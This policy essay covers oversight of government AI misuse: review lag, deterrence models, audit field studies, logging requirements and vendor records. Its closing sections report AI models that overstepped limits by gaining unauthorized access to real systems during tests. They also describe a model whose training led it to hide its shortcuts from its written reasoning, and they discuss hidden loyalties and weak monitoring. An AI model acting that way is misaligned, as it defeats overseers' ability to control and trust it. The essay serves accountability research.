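Here *d* is the chance that the overseer detects the misuse at all, and *s* is the chance that someone then stops it. *T* is the average time until the misuse becomes irreversible, and *L* is the average review lag, both measured from the start of the misuse.

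The fraction is the chance that the overseer's warning arrives before the point of no return. This holds if the two times are independent and exponentially distributed, so that the chance of either event happening tomorrow doesn't depend on how long people have already waited. The warning then arrives at a rate of 1/*L* a day and the point of no return at a rate of 1/*T*. The chance that the warning comes first is its share of the combined rate, which simplifies to *T*/(*T* + *L*).

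Nobody has measured *d* or *s* for misuse of frontier AI, so the inputs below are only illustrative. If both are 0.5, even instant oversight prevents the misuse at most 25% of the time.

| Average time until irreversible (*T*) | Review lag of 240 days | Review lag of 30 days | Review lag of 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.1% | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| 30 days | 3% | 12.5% | 24% |
| 3 years | 21% | 24% | 25% |

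The 240-day lag is about as long as the Pentagon IG's Signal review took. For misuse that becomes irreversible in about a month, cutting the lag from 240 days to one makes prevention almost nine times as likely. For misuse that takes three years to become irreversible, the same cut raises the chance of prevention only from 21% to 25%. Ordinary IG reviews are therefore nearly fast enough for a slow surveillance program, but almost useless against a plot that takes a few weeks.

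Speed alone is never enough, because even an instant warning would leave the chance of prevention at 25%. Raising it further would take better detection or a stronger power to stop the misuse. With a one-day lag and a 30-day misuse, raising *s* from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase the chance of prevention from 24% to 44%. With a 240-day lag, the same change would increase it only from 3% to 5%, since whoever held the power would usually hear too late to use it. Speed and stop authority therefore each make the other more valuable. The NSA's IG could not stop the surveillance program and had no willing listener who could, so a quicker warning to the White House would have changed little.

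The exponential assumption overstates how well slow reviews work, because it allows a review that averages 240 days to finish occasionally in the first week, which an ordinary audit could hardly do. If every review took exactly 240 days, the chance of preventing the 30-day misuse would fall from 3% to less than one in 10,000. The chance in the three-year case would barely change, at about 20%.

The two times aren't independent either. Officials who know that a review has started may hurry, and those who control access can slow the review, as the White House did by keeping the surveillance program from the NSA's IG. Both would make prevention less likely than the formula predicts. But insiders have more opportunities to report a slow misuse, so *d* is probably higher for a three-year program than for a one-month plot, which widens the gap between slow and fast misuse.

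The formula also treats harm as a single event, which fits a coup better than a military campaign. Each strike in Iran was irreversible within minutes, but stopping the campaign partway through would still have prevented the remaining strikes. If the 13,000 strikes were evenly spaced, about 9,600 came after the tenth day. For repeated harms like these, the formula can considerably understate the value of a late warning.

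Under the model, a rough standard is that the review lag must be no more than a ninth of the time until the misuse becomes irreversible to get nine-tenths of the possible benefit of speed. An overseer would have about four months to catch a surveillance program that becomes irreversible after three years, three days to catch a plot that takes a month, and under three hours to catch one that takes a day. A hidden loyalty could fall anywhere in this range, depending on how soon agencies came to rely on the altered AI model.

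In the defense secretary's drone example, preparations began three weeks before the vote, so the overseer would have a little over two days. An IG who noticed the lifted geofence on the first day and sent a seven-day letter that took the full week to reach Congress would get three-quarters of the possible benefit. That is much better than an ordinary audit, but it depends on the IG finding out at once. An approver who has to agree beforehand doesn't face this problem.

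The model counts only attempted misuse. It leaves out misuse that officials decide against because they expect a later audit, so slow reviews could be more useful than these figures indicate.

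## Whether the prospect of a later audit deters

A late audit can still prevent misuse if officials expect it and fear the consequences. Delay matters less for deterrence than for stopping misuse in progress, because an official who expects to go to prison in three years may behave almost as well as one who expects to go in three months. Deterrence depends more on whether anyone will still be able to send the official to prison than on how soon the audit happens.

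### The economics of punishment

The standard account of deterrence comes from economics. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offense when they expect to get more out of it than they could get by using their time and resources in other ways. In his model, the expected benefit of an offense is

*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*).

Here *p* is the chance of conviction, *Y* is what the offender gains (including any psychological reward), and *f* is the punishment, expressed as an amount of money. *U* is the value the offender places on each outcome. Raising either *p* or *f* makes the offense less attractive.

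If offenders are indifferent to risk, deterrence depends only on the chance of conviction multiplied by the penalty. A 10% chance of losing $100,000 then deters as well as a 50% chance of losing $20,000. Because catching people is expensive, Becker concluded that a government facing such offenders should catch few of them and punish those few severely. This would suit an IG's office, which can examine only a small part of what its agency does. But he also noted that judges commonly believe the chance of conviction matters more than the severity of the punishment. In his model, that is true of offenders who like taking risks. If officials who misuse AI like taking risks, rare audits with harsh penalties would deter them less than multiplying the chance by the penalty suggests.

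Punishment after the event also requires someone to punish who has something to lose. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compared making people pay for the harm they cause with regulating their behavior beforehand. He identified four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the people responsible could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run.

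A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), shows how the second and third considerations weaken liability. In the model, people decide how much to spend on preventing an accident based only on what they expect to pay if it happens. That amount is the chance of a lawsuit multiplied by the harm or their total assets, whichever is smaller. Suppose a company with $1 million could cause $10 million of harm and would then face a 50% chance of a lawsuit. It will take only as much care as it would to prevent a $500,000 harm that it was sure to pay for.

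If people's assets or the chance of a lawsuit is low enough, regulation alone is best and liability adds nothing. In less extreme cases the best policy combines the two, often with looser rules than regulation alone would need, because the threat of liability makes some people do more than the rules require.

Shavell was writing about accidents, but a similar choice arises with deliberate misuse of AI, where prior approval is a form of regulation, and audit and prosecution take the place of liability. Officials can lose their savings, careers and freedom. That may be enough to deter modest misuse, and Congress could then keep the approval rules light. Stricter rules would hold up many honest requests, and approvers usually know less about an official's reasons for using a model than the official does.

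Another assumption of the model is that people cannot act until they meet the regulator's standard. A president willing to defy the courts might also ignore an approval rule, so the rule would need enforcement the president couldn't bypass, such as drones that will not launch without a second code.

### When success removes the punisher

Liability is weakest when officials try to seize power, because if they succeed, they may control the prosecutors and courts that would have punished them. If they fail, the state can imprison them, but that punishment is tiny compared with the harm they risked doing to the country.

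Let *q* be the chance that the attempt succeeds, *G* the gain from success, and *F* the penalty. *p* is now the chance of punishment after a failed attempt. The attempt pays when

*qG* > (1 − *q*)*pF*.

Suppose *G* is 100, *F* is 50 and *p* is 0.9. If the attempt has a 10% chance of success, the expected gain is 10 and the expected punishment is 40.5, so the threat deters it. If the chance of success is 50%, the expected gain is 50 and the expected punishment is only 22.5, so the threat doesn't. Even perfect auditing after the event couldn't deter this official, because it could at most make punishment certain after a failure, which would raise the expected punishment only to 25.

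The same formula gives the chance of success above which an attempt pays. The gain is 100 throughout:

| Chance of punishment after failure (*p*) | Penalty (*F*) | The attempt pays if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 31% |
| 1 | 50 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 500 | 82% |

Harsher penalties help more than more certain ones here, but penalties can only be so harsh. To deter an attempt with a 90% chance of success, the penalty would have to be ten times as bad as the prize is good.

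Ordinary theft is easier to deter than a seizure of power, because a thief can get away with the money and still go to prison later. If a theft is worth 20 and the expected punishment is 45, stealing isn't worthwhile however skilled the thief is. A seizure of power worth 20 would be worthwhile once its chance of success passed 69%, because success would let the perpetrators avoid the punishment.

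The numbers are invented, and leaders who overrate their chances would be even harder to deter. Plotters who succeed can still be convicted later. Chun Doo-hwan took power in South Korea after a coup in December 1979, and a court convicted him in 1996. But such a distant risk adds little deterrence. If successful plotters in the example had a 10% chance of eventually facing the same penalty, the expected punishment for the attempt with even odds would rise from 22.5 to 25.

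Later scrutiny could even make an attempt more attractive. The inequality assumes that officials who do nothing lose nothing. But suppose a president expects to lose 30 on leaving office, because investigators will then uncover earlier abuses. An attempt to stay in power with a 20% chance of success has an expected value of −16, which is better than −30. This favors catching abuses early, while the people responsible still have little to fear from leaving office.

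Overseers who can block an action reduce *q*, so they can deter a plot without being certain to stop it. If an approval rule cut the chance of success from 50% to 25%, the expected gain would fall to 25 and the expected punishment would rise to about 34, so the attempt would no longer be worthwhile. Punishment still matters, because without it even a plot with a 25% chance of success would be worth trying.

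### Village roads in Indonesia

The best field evidence that audits deter comes from studies of ordinary corruption. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Olken ran an experiment in 608 villages in Java, Indonesia, that were about to build roads with government money. A project normally had about a 4% chance of an audit by the central government. Olken randomly selected groups of neighboring villages, 283 villages in all, where officials learned before construction began that auditors would definitely come and would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

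Olken measured how much money went missing by comparing what each village said it had spent on its road with an estimate of what the road had actually cost. For the estimate, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to work out how much sand, rock and gravel they contained, and surveyors checked local prices and wages. Olken also had four short test roads built to measure how much material is lost when none is stolen.

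About 28% of road spending was missing in the villages without a guaranteed audit, and about 19% in the villages with one. Across his estimates, Olken puts the reduction at about eight percentage points, or roughly 30% of the original level. The exact size is uncertain because one estimate is under five points and could be due to chance.

The threat of an audit seems to have discouraged people from taking project money, even when the audit came too late to save any of it. Auditors visited some villages both during and after construction and others only afterward, and Olken found no significant difference between the two groups. The final audits took place in September 2004, about a year after the experiment began and after the engineers had measured the roads.

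But almost a fifth of the money went missing even where officials knew auditors were coming. The auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages, but most of the problems were procedural, such as missing receipts, and would not have supported a prosecution. Where the village head faced an election within two years, and so had more to fear from voters, Olken's estimates imply that audits reduced missing spending to about 6%. This weakens the case that audits would deter misuse aimed at elections, because the officials responsible would be trying to escape the voters' judgment.

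### Brazil's audit lottery

In Indonesia the audits were certain, which an IG could rarely promise. Since 2003, Brazil's federal comptroller's office has instead held public lotteries to choose which municipalities to audit for their use of federal money. It sends 10 to 15 auditors to each chosen municipality for a week or two, then publishes their report online and sends it to prosecutors and the police.

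In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) used the fact that the lottery had picked some municipalities more than once. Within each round, they compared municipalities that had been audited before with those facing their first audit. Auditors found 7.9% fewer acts of corruption in the previously audited municipalities, but no clear difference in mismanagement, such as badly completed documents.

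The program as a whole probably deters more than this, because mayors in the comparison group also knew about the lottery and were affected by news of other audits. In municipalities with a local AM radio station, each additional audited neighbor reduced corruption by 7.5%. Neighbors' audits had no detectable effect in places without local media.

The courts were an important part of the threat. An earlier audit made a police crackdown or the conviction of a mayor about 20% more likely, mainly in municipalities that had a judicial district. Using a model of how mayors and voters behave, Avis and colleagues estimate that 72% of the fall in corruption came from mayors' fear of legal consequences. That share depends on the model's assumptions, but it fits the pattern in the convictions.

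A moderate chance of an audit can change behavior. In another Brazilian experiment that Avis and colleagues describe, the comptroller's office told 120 municipalities that in a year it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random. This raised each one's risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchasing that involved waste or corruption fell by about a fifth. In Puerto Rico, by contrast, audit reports published just before elections reduced corruption only temporarily. Avis and colleagues point out that Brazilian mayors can't anticipate a random audit. IGs could copy this by choosing at random which AI systems to examine each quarter, so that no office could count on avoiding an examination.

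### Moving to what auditors don't check

Officials can also respond to audits by changing how they cheat. In the Javanese villages with a guaranteed audit, relatives of the person running the project became 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of village officials became eight points more likely. The auditors didn't check whom the project had hired. Olken suspects that nepotism replaced some of the theft, although he accepts that officials might have hired relatives because they expected them to work harder.

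*Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2017) found a similar problem in Chile, where audits pushed public bodies toward a less competitive way of buying. The study compared bodies just above and just below a cutoff in the risk scores that the national comptroller used to decide whom to audit. After audits, agencies held fewer auctions and bought more directly from suppliers they had chosen. Auditors had more to check in an auction than in a direct purchase. Honest officials had a reason to switch too, because with more rules to follow, there were more that an auditor could accuse them of breaking.

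An IG who audited only an agency's official AI system might similarly push its staff toward a contractor's model, or a commercial chatbot on a personal phone. The people who switched might include careful analysts worried about making a technical mistake, and the agency would lose its record of what they did. To avoid this, the IG would have to examine the informal tools at least as closely as the official one.

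### Which kinds of AI misuse are similar

All three studies are about public money. Officials had repeated opportunities to misuse it, and courts and voters could still punish them afterward. Some misuse of AI by mid-level officials is much like this. For example, an analyst might use a model to search for information about a former partner, or a manager at a benefits agency might use one to pick out critics' applications for extra checks.

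People who repeatedly misuse a system are easier to catch. If auditors examine a random 2% of the entries in an audit log, they have a 2% chance of seeing any single improper search. If an analyst makes 50 improper searches, they have a 64% chance of seeing at least one, though they would still have to recognize it as improper. The risk also accumulated in Brazil's audit lottery, where a mayor's chance of being audited averaged only 1.3% in any one round but ranged from 8.6% to 26.4% over a whole term, depending on the state.

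American IGs can also credibly threaten prosecution. Dorgelo, Romig and colleagues report in *Trump Administration's Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries* (2025) that IG investigations led to 3,675 criminal prosecutions in fiscal year 2024, though many defendants were presumably outsiders who had defrauded government programs.

But deterrence depends on what officials believe about the risk of being caught. If Brazilian mayors behaved better after hearing about a neighbor's audit, American officials may behave worse after hearing that the president has fired an IG. Dorgelo and colleagues, writing for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank critical of the administration, counted 17 removals of Senate-confirmed IGs by October 2025. They found that IGs had published few investigations of alleged misconduct by the administration in its first nine months.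 They acknowledge that thorough investigations take a long time. The small number therefore doesn't prove that the remaining IGs were afraid, but an official deciding whether to misuse an AI system might still conclude that the risk had fallen.

A bid for lasting power is very different from stealing from a road project. It may happen only once, so auditors may not get repeated chances to notice it. The people involved may value the prize far more than they fear any penalty, and the courts may be unable to act afterward. We therefore shouldn't expect the prospect of an audit to deter such a bid the way it reduced corruption in Java and Brazil.

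Other cases fall between these extremes. An engineer might need to train a hidden loyalty into a model only once, but auditors could discover it at any time while the model was in use. A surveillance program might begin as repeated, fairly minor abuse. Audits would deter it best at that stage, before anyone tried to use its files to hold on to power.

### Subordinates who expect questions

Defenders of later audits can reply that leaders rarely act alone. Even if a president can't be deterred, a plan to misuse AI might need hundreds of people who would gain much less from it and could still go to prison if it failed. The reviews after September 11 support part of this argument, because their consequences fell mainly on junior and mid-level employees. That may be unfair, but it gives employees at those levels reason to worry about the next review.

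The inequality shows why subordinates might refuse. Suppose a leader would gain 100 from success and an aide only 10, and each would have a 90% chance of a penalty of 50 if the plot failed. The leader would go ahead if the chance of success was above 31%, but the aide would join only if it was above 82%. Refusals would also reduce the plot's chance of success, giving others more reason to refuse.

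Leaders can change this calculation by threatening people who refuse. If the aide expected to lose 30 for having refused a plot that then succeeded, joining would be worthwhile once the plot's chance of success exceeded 53%. If a promised pardon also cut the aide's chance of punishment after failure to 20%, that threshold would fall to 20%. The aide might doubt the promise, though, because a president who lost office after a failed plot could no longer keep it.

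There is little clear evidence of how much subordinates fear later scrutiny. FBI agents used exigent letters much less once they knew that the IG was investigating, but this only required them to give up a convenience, not to defy a president. In South Korea, Colonel Kim refused to clear the helicopters because nobody could explain the flights, and as far as we know he wasn't thinking about a later inquiry. The five commanders who received long prison sentences had obeyed, so the risk of prison evidently didn't deter them.

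Automation weakens the argument because fewer people have to agree, and the AI systems that replace the others have no careers to lose and can't go to prison. If a plan needs 50 people and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them take part is about 0.5%. If AI systems do most of the work and the plan needs only three people, the chance rises to 73%. In practice it would probably be higher, since a leader who needs only three people can choose the most loyal.

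Automation might help auditors, because responsibility would be harder to hide among three people than among 50. But the aide in the example already had a 90% chance of being punished if the plot failed. Making punishment certain would only raise the chance of success the aide needed to join from 82% to 83%. The same automation could raise the plot's actual chance of success by much more than that, making the aide more willing to join.

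Congress could preserve some of this deterrent by requiring named officials to sign personally for the most dangerous uses of AI, even where software could do the job without them. Each signature would give a later investigator someone to question, and officials would know this when asked to sign.

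## What auditors can see in government AI systems

A signature helps a later investigator only if the investigator can also find out what the AI system did next. So far, IGs and GAO have mostly examined how agencies manage AI, and their published reports contain little about what officials have asked the systems to do.

### What watchdogs have examined

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, is the broadest recent review. It covers "Responsible AI", the Defense Department's name for its effort to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. Officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. They thought the real total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

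Few people work on keeping those uses responsible. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the Responsible AI Division had filled three of its 10 authorized positions by February. Officials didn't expect to fill the rest while the office was being reorganized. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post that quotes GAO's report at length, adds that a council meant to coordinate the work department-wide did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished. The division's job is also mixed, since officials told GAO that it was supposed to speed up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, while also "streamlining policy/regulatory barriers".

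GAO surveyed 10 parts of the department, including the Army and Cyber Command, about one use of AI each. EconoTimes reports these answers:

- Four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI principles.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. The other seven said someone would.
- Four had not identified the system's operational risks.
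- Nine had set up an oversight body in their guidance, or had started to.

Some of these systems are weapons. Eisner (2026) mentions projects for recognizing targets and defeating camouflage in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

GAO cautions that the 10 cases can't represent the whole department. The survey also relied on each office's account of its own system, and it closed in August 2025, 14 months before GAO published. GAO updated its case summaries to March 2026, but agencies may have replaced some of the models since then.

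The Veterans Affairs (VA) IG came closer to examining actual use in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), which covers two general-purpose chat tools that VA staff may use with patients' information. Inspectors read 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another and classed 79 as clinical, most of them for drafting medical notes. The department had not labeled the chat tools "high-impact", which would have required testing, monitoring and human oversight. It had given that label to a separate tool that listens to appointments and drafts notes, which is much the same work. VA leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine. The IG called this comparison flawed because the tools write new text that can end up in a patient's record.

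The review also found that nobody could tell which records AI had written, because the department doesn't label them. VA staff report medical errors and near misses through a system that receives about 180,000 reports a year. The IG searched it for mentions of AI and found none. The official who handles AI for the department's patient safety center said staff might file an incident under another category without noting AI's part in it, so AI may have contributed to incidents that the search missed.

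The VA inspector general published this review 240 days after starting it, about as long as the Pentagon IG took to review the Signal chat. But it had already issued a warning after 93 days, in VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the department responded by bringing patient safety staff into its AI planning. Interim warnings like this are a practical way to reduce the delay caused by long reviews. The main fixes will take longer, and the department's target for them is April 2027.

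Two more reviews began in the summer of 2026. HHS OIG's *Audit of HHS Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), announced on July 2, will determine whether the Department of Health and Human Services has set up AI governance that meets federal and departmental requirements. The department's uses of AI include public health surveillance and fraud detection. DoD OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), announced on June 29, will check on unfinished recommendations from five earlier reports. Two of the five concern quantum technology and two are classified. According to DoD OIG, the fifth, from November 2024, found that the Pentagon's chief AI office was overdue in producing an AI policy and a plan for carrying out its AI strategy.

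### Good management doesn't rule out misuse

These reviews are mainly about governance, meaning whether an agency has policies, an inventory of its systems and enough staff. A GAO review of how agencies buy AI was also about process, and GAO found that agencies weren't yet systematically collecting lessons from their purchases. A conduct review would examine whether officials had used a system lawfully on a particular occasion. The Justice Department IG's work on exigent letters and the Carter Page applications were both conduct reviews. None of the published AI reviews set out to examine conduct, and VA OIG notes that its findings do not "establish legal liability".

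There may be reviews of government conduct with AI that the public can't read. The two classified reports in the Pentagon IG's follow-up cover intelligence agencies' use of language technology and the adoption of Maven, the targeting platform, by the agency that analyzes satellite images. These subjects are closely related to surveillance and the use of force.

A system can pass a governance audit while an official misuses it. Suppose a border agency has a model that searches travel and phone records for smugglers. The agency has listed the model in its inventory, trained the staff, tested for errors and appointed a committee that reviews the model's accuracy every month. An official then asks the model for everyone who has traveled with the staff of a senator's campaign. An auditor checking governance would find every required document in place. The accuracy reviews might not help, because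 the list of travelers could be accurate. To find the misuse, an auditor would have to read the requests and check whether each was related to smuggling.

Auditors probably favor governance partly because they can check it against written requirements. The White House budget office has told agencies what they must do about high-impact AI. Fewer rules cover which searches or targets are acceptable, and an auditor who wanted to judge a particular search or target would need detailed records that an agency might not have.

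Governance audits still help uncover misuse indirectly. Investigators can use an inventory to identify which systems to examine, and labels on AI-written documents would let them find those documents. An office that doesn't know whether anyone monitors its system is also unlikely to know how people use it. But a clean governance audit is very weak evidence that officials haven't misused the system, and Congress could easily find one more reassuring than it should.

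### The double black box

Conduct reviews are harder when the program is secret. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, law professor Ashley Deeks argues that AI adds a second layer of obscurity to national security decisions. The outer box is classification, which hides these decisions from the public, and Congress often lacks the staff and expertise to examine them. The inner box is the model, because even its programmers generally can't follow how it reached a recommendation.

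Deeks thinks the two black boxes, government secrecy and opaque AI, make each other worse. Overseers already struggle to find out whether a secret activity is lawful, and now they also have to work out whether using a particular AI tool complied with the law. It is also already hard to decide who is to blame for a bad decision, and a serious error by an algorithm makes that harder. Deeks argues that groups working in secret drift into error more easily, even without bad intent, and that outsiders with different priorities help correct them.

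According to *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's 2025 book, government lawyers will struggle to trace the data used to train a model, especially if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress might not know that intelligence officers had used AI to produce an important report, so they wouldn't know to ask about it.

Patel also criticizes the main remedy, Deeks's proposal that Congress require notice of some high-risk uses of AI, as it does for covert action. A covert action is a distinct event, but an AI system that supports a military command may run all day in the background, so Congress would have to define which AI-assisted decisions it wanted to hear about. An IG choosing what to audit has the same problem. Patel is more hopeful about publishing some information. Congress required the government to consider declassifying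 important opinions of the FISA court, and the public learned a good deal from the released opinions about programs that had been secret for years.

How much government secrecy and the opacity of AI systems obstruct an inspector general depends on the type of misuse. Secrecy hinders inspectors general less than it hinders courts or reporters, though it kept the NSA's inspector general from learning of the agency's post-9/11 warrantless surveillance program for ten months.

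The model's opacity matters little in the surveillance case because the evidence is in the official's request, which is outside the model. An investigator can see that an official asked for a list of a senator's campaign staff without understanding why the model listed certain travelers. If officials state the purpose of a request at all, they do so in ordinary language. In the hidden loyalty case, the evidence may be only inside the model, so opacity is the main obstacle.

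An official might also blame the model. Suppose a manager denies permits to an administration's critics and says that the model scored them as high risk. An investigator could run the model on pairs of applications that differ only in whether the applicant is a critic, and compare the scores. This test requires access to the same version of the model and the data it used at the time, but not an understanding of the model's internal workings. If the agency had since updated the model and kept no copy of the old version, the manager's excuse might be impossible to check.

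### What a log must contain

An investigator may be unable to prove anything from an agency's audit log. Under the formal test in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, a record is enough to answer a yes-or-no question about past events only if some procedure would recover the correct answer from it in every case the question covers. If two sequences of events would leave identical logs, and officials broke the law in only one of them, the investigator cannot determine from the log which one happened.

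Suppose a log entry records that an analyst's model read a citizen's messages at 2 p.m. and that the system permitted it. The entry would be the same whether the analyst had a valid warrant or a judge had withdrawn the warrant at noon and nobody had updated the system.

This is why the paper wants records to include legal labels and the connections between events, such as whether a warrant was still in force when someone relied on it. It applies this to four questions, which are adapted here to government agencies:

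| Question for the investigator | What a basic log contains | What else the record needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the agency? | Someone sent a file | The legal category of the contents, and whether the destination was outside the agency |
| Could a person have stopped the action? | The action took place | Who had authority to stop it, and how long they had |
| Did information cross an internal barrier? | One agent read a restricted file and another sent a message | Whether the message drew on the file |
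| Was the authorization valid? | Someone used it | Who granted it, what it covered, and whether anyone had revoked it by then |

The question about stopping an action matters for embedded oversight as well as for audits. If a log records only that a drone launched, an inspector general can't later establish whether the operator with authority to stop it had ten minutes to act or two seconds.

The paper treats these additions as necessary but not sufficient, because someone could still attach false labels or leave out events. The test also applies only to facts about particular events, not to broader properties such as fairness. The test has not been tried in practice. The paper describes a planned experiment in which three panels of experts would answer the same questions, one using a basic log, one using a log with connections, and one using a log with connections and legal labels.

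Another limit is that the crucial fact in political misuse is often the official's motive. A log can record the reason an official gave for a search, but it can't show whether that was the real reason. An IG would still need to interview people and read their emails. The log would help by letting the IG ask about specific searches, since those questions are harder for a witness to dismiss than general ones.

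Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, give a more concrete list of what to record. They work for JFrog, a software vendor, and designed their format for AI agents that write code. Each session's log would contain, in order, the prompts, the agent's actions and their results. It could also record which model the user requested and which one actually ran. Anyone investigating a hidden loyalty would need to know exactly which version did the work. A separate signed statement would name the person accountable for the result and could name any human reviewers.

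A digital signature on these records would have limited value. As Kainan and Hershman explain, a valid signature shows who produced a record and that nobody has since altered it. It doesn't show that the record is complete or true, and it doesn't stop someone from deleting it. An investigator therefore also needs an independent way to know how many records there should be.

### The vendor's missing copy

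Investigators who suspect that a record is incomplete usually look for another copy. In the exigent letters case, the phone companies had received the FBI's letters, so the Bureau didn't hold the only evidence. An AI vendor could provide similar evidence, but government contracts often forbid vendors to keep any record of what officials asked.

This restriction hinders IGs because they can subpoena a vendor but not a federal agency. If the vendor has kept no records, the IG must rely on the agency's cooperation. The Pentagon's IG could still compel the vendor's engineers to testify, but the engineers could probably say more about how they built the system than about how officials used it.

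Agencies have good reasons for these contracts. A company that stored millions of classified requests would be an attractive target for foreign spies, and citizens might not want a private firm to keep their tax or medical records. Congress could reduce the conflict by having someone outside the agency keep a digest of each record, a short code that software computes from the record's contents. Nobody could read the original request from a properly designed digest, but an investigator could detect a later change or deletion by comparing the digests with the agency's log. The digests wouldn't show what a missing record had contained, and they wouldn't help with a request that nobody had logged.

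### OpenAI's program for overseers

Vendors can also help overseers examine the records that agencies do keep. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (August 18, 2026) announced a program for government oversight bodies. The company plans to provide $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products over the following year. It will also work with these bodies to test tools for examining the records of AI-assisted decisions, including what officials entered, what the AI produced and which other software it used. The company says the tools will work with other companies' models where feasible.

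OpenAI says the participating institutions will keep control of the evidence, outputs and findings, and that only authorized government officials will have access to them. This is better than having the vendor hold the evidence, because the vendor would then learn what an IG was investigating. But the public wouldn't see the results unless an institution published them. OpenAI also says that elected officials and public institutions, not the company, should oversee the government.

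OpenAI has a commercial interest in national security agencies using its models, which they may find easier to justify if overseers seem well equipped. Some of the $5 million will come as credits, which can introduce an IG's office to OpenAI's products and leave the office paying for them once the credits run out. An IG might then use one OpenAI model to review decisions an agency made with another. If both models shared a flaw or hidden loyalty, the reviewing model might miss it. An oversight body could reduce this risk by having human reviewers and a different company's model check a sample of the results.

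The program is also small. Split equally among the 70 statutory IGs, $5 million would come to about $71,000 each, and the offer isn't limited to IGs. The $5 million could pay for a useful pilot in a few offices, but it wouldn't replace the staff that some oversight offices have lost.

### How well AI can read the records

OpenAI argues that small teams can't manually review systems that work at machine speed, and this seems right. Some IGs already use AI to read evidence. *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) reported that the VA IG's office uses Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts, documents and questionnaires. The office also used it when reviewing VA's chat tools, including Copilot Chat itself. According to the office, the team wrote standard prompts, had colleagues review them, and checked the output against the original material.

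Anthropic recently ran a far larger search, looking for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the search. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff discovered these while preparing material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident among them.

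Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to read the flagged transcripts and about 4,000 years to read all of them.

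This is good evidence that AI can make a huge archive searchable. The first search missed an incident because it had not covered all the relevant records, and preparing for an outside review exposed the gap. An IG using AI would likewise need to check that an agency had handed over everything before trusting a search that found nothing. Anthropic's reviewers also knew what they were looking for, and internet access leaves recognizable traces, but a politically motivated search of travel records might look like an ordinary one. Software could narrow down the candidates, but someone who understood the agency's work and the current politics would probably have to judge them.

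Auditors also take a risk if they rely on what a model writes about its own work. Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they act, but this account may not be candid. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally made a model's written reasoning less candid. Engineers meant to penalize the model for taking shortcuts, but the penalty was mistakenly applied to its written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

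An auditor who read only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement and missed that the model was leaving a growing share of its shortcuts out of that reasoning. Google cites the episode to explain why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Auditors should therefore use written reasoning to find leads, and base their findings on records of what a system did, such as which files it opened and which messages it sent. They should also ask the vendor whether training could have affected the reasoning, because an agency that bought the finished model might not know.

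The Google result matters less when the misuse is in an official's own request, because a complete log would contain that request regardless of what the model wrote afterward. It matters more for AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and for models with hidden loyalties, where the evidence is the model's behavior.

### Outside experts with inside access

To investigate the model itself, an IG would need experts with access to more than the vendor's public statements. Two recent METR reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report illustrate what such access can achieve. They cover dangers from the AI itself rather than misuse by officials, but the experts were in much the same position as an auditor looking for a hidden loyalty.

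The more limited review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared in October. It assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from an internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

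The experts' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So even modest access changed what the experts believed, and an IG who relied on a vendor's published report could form too favorable a view.

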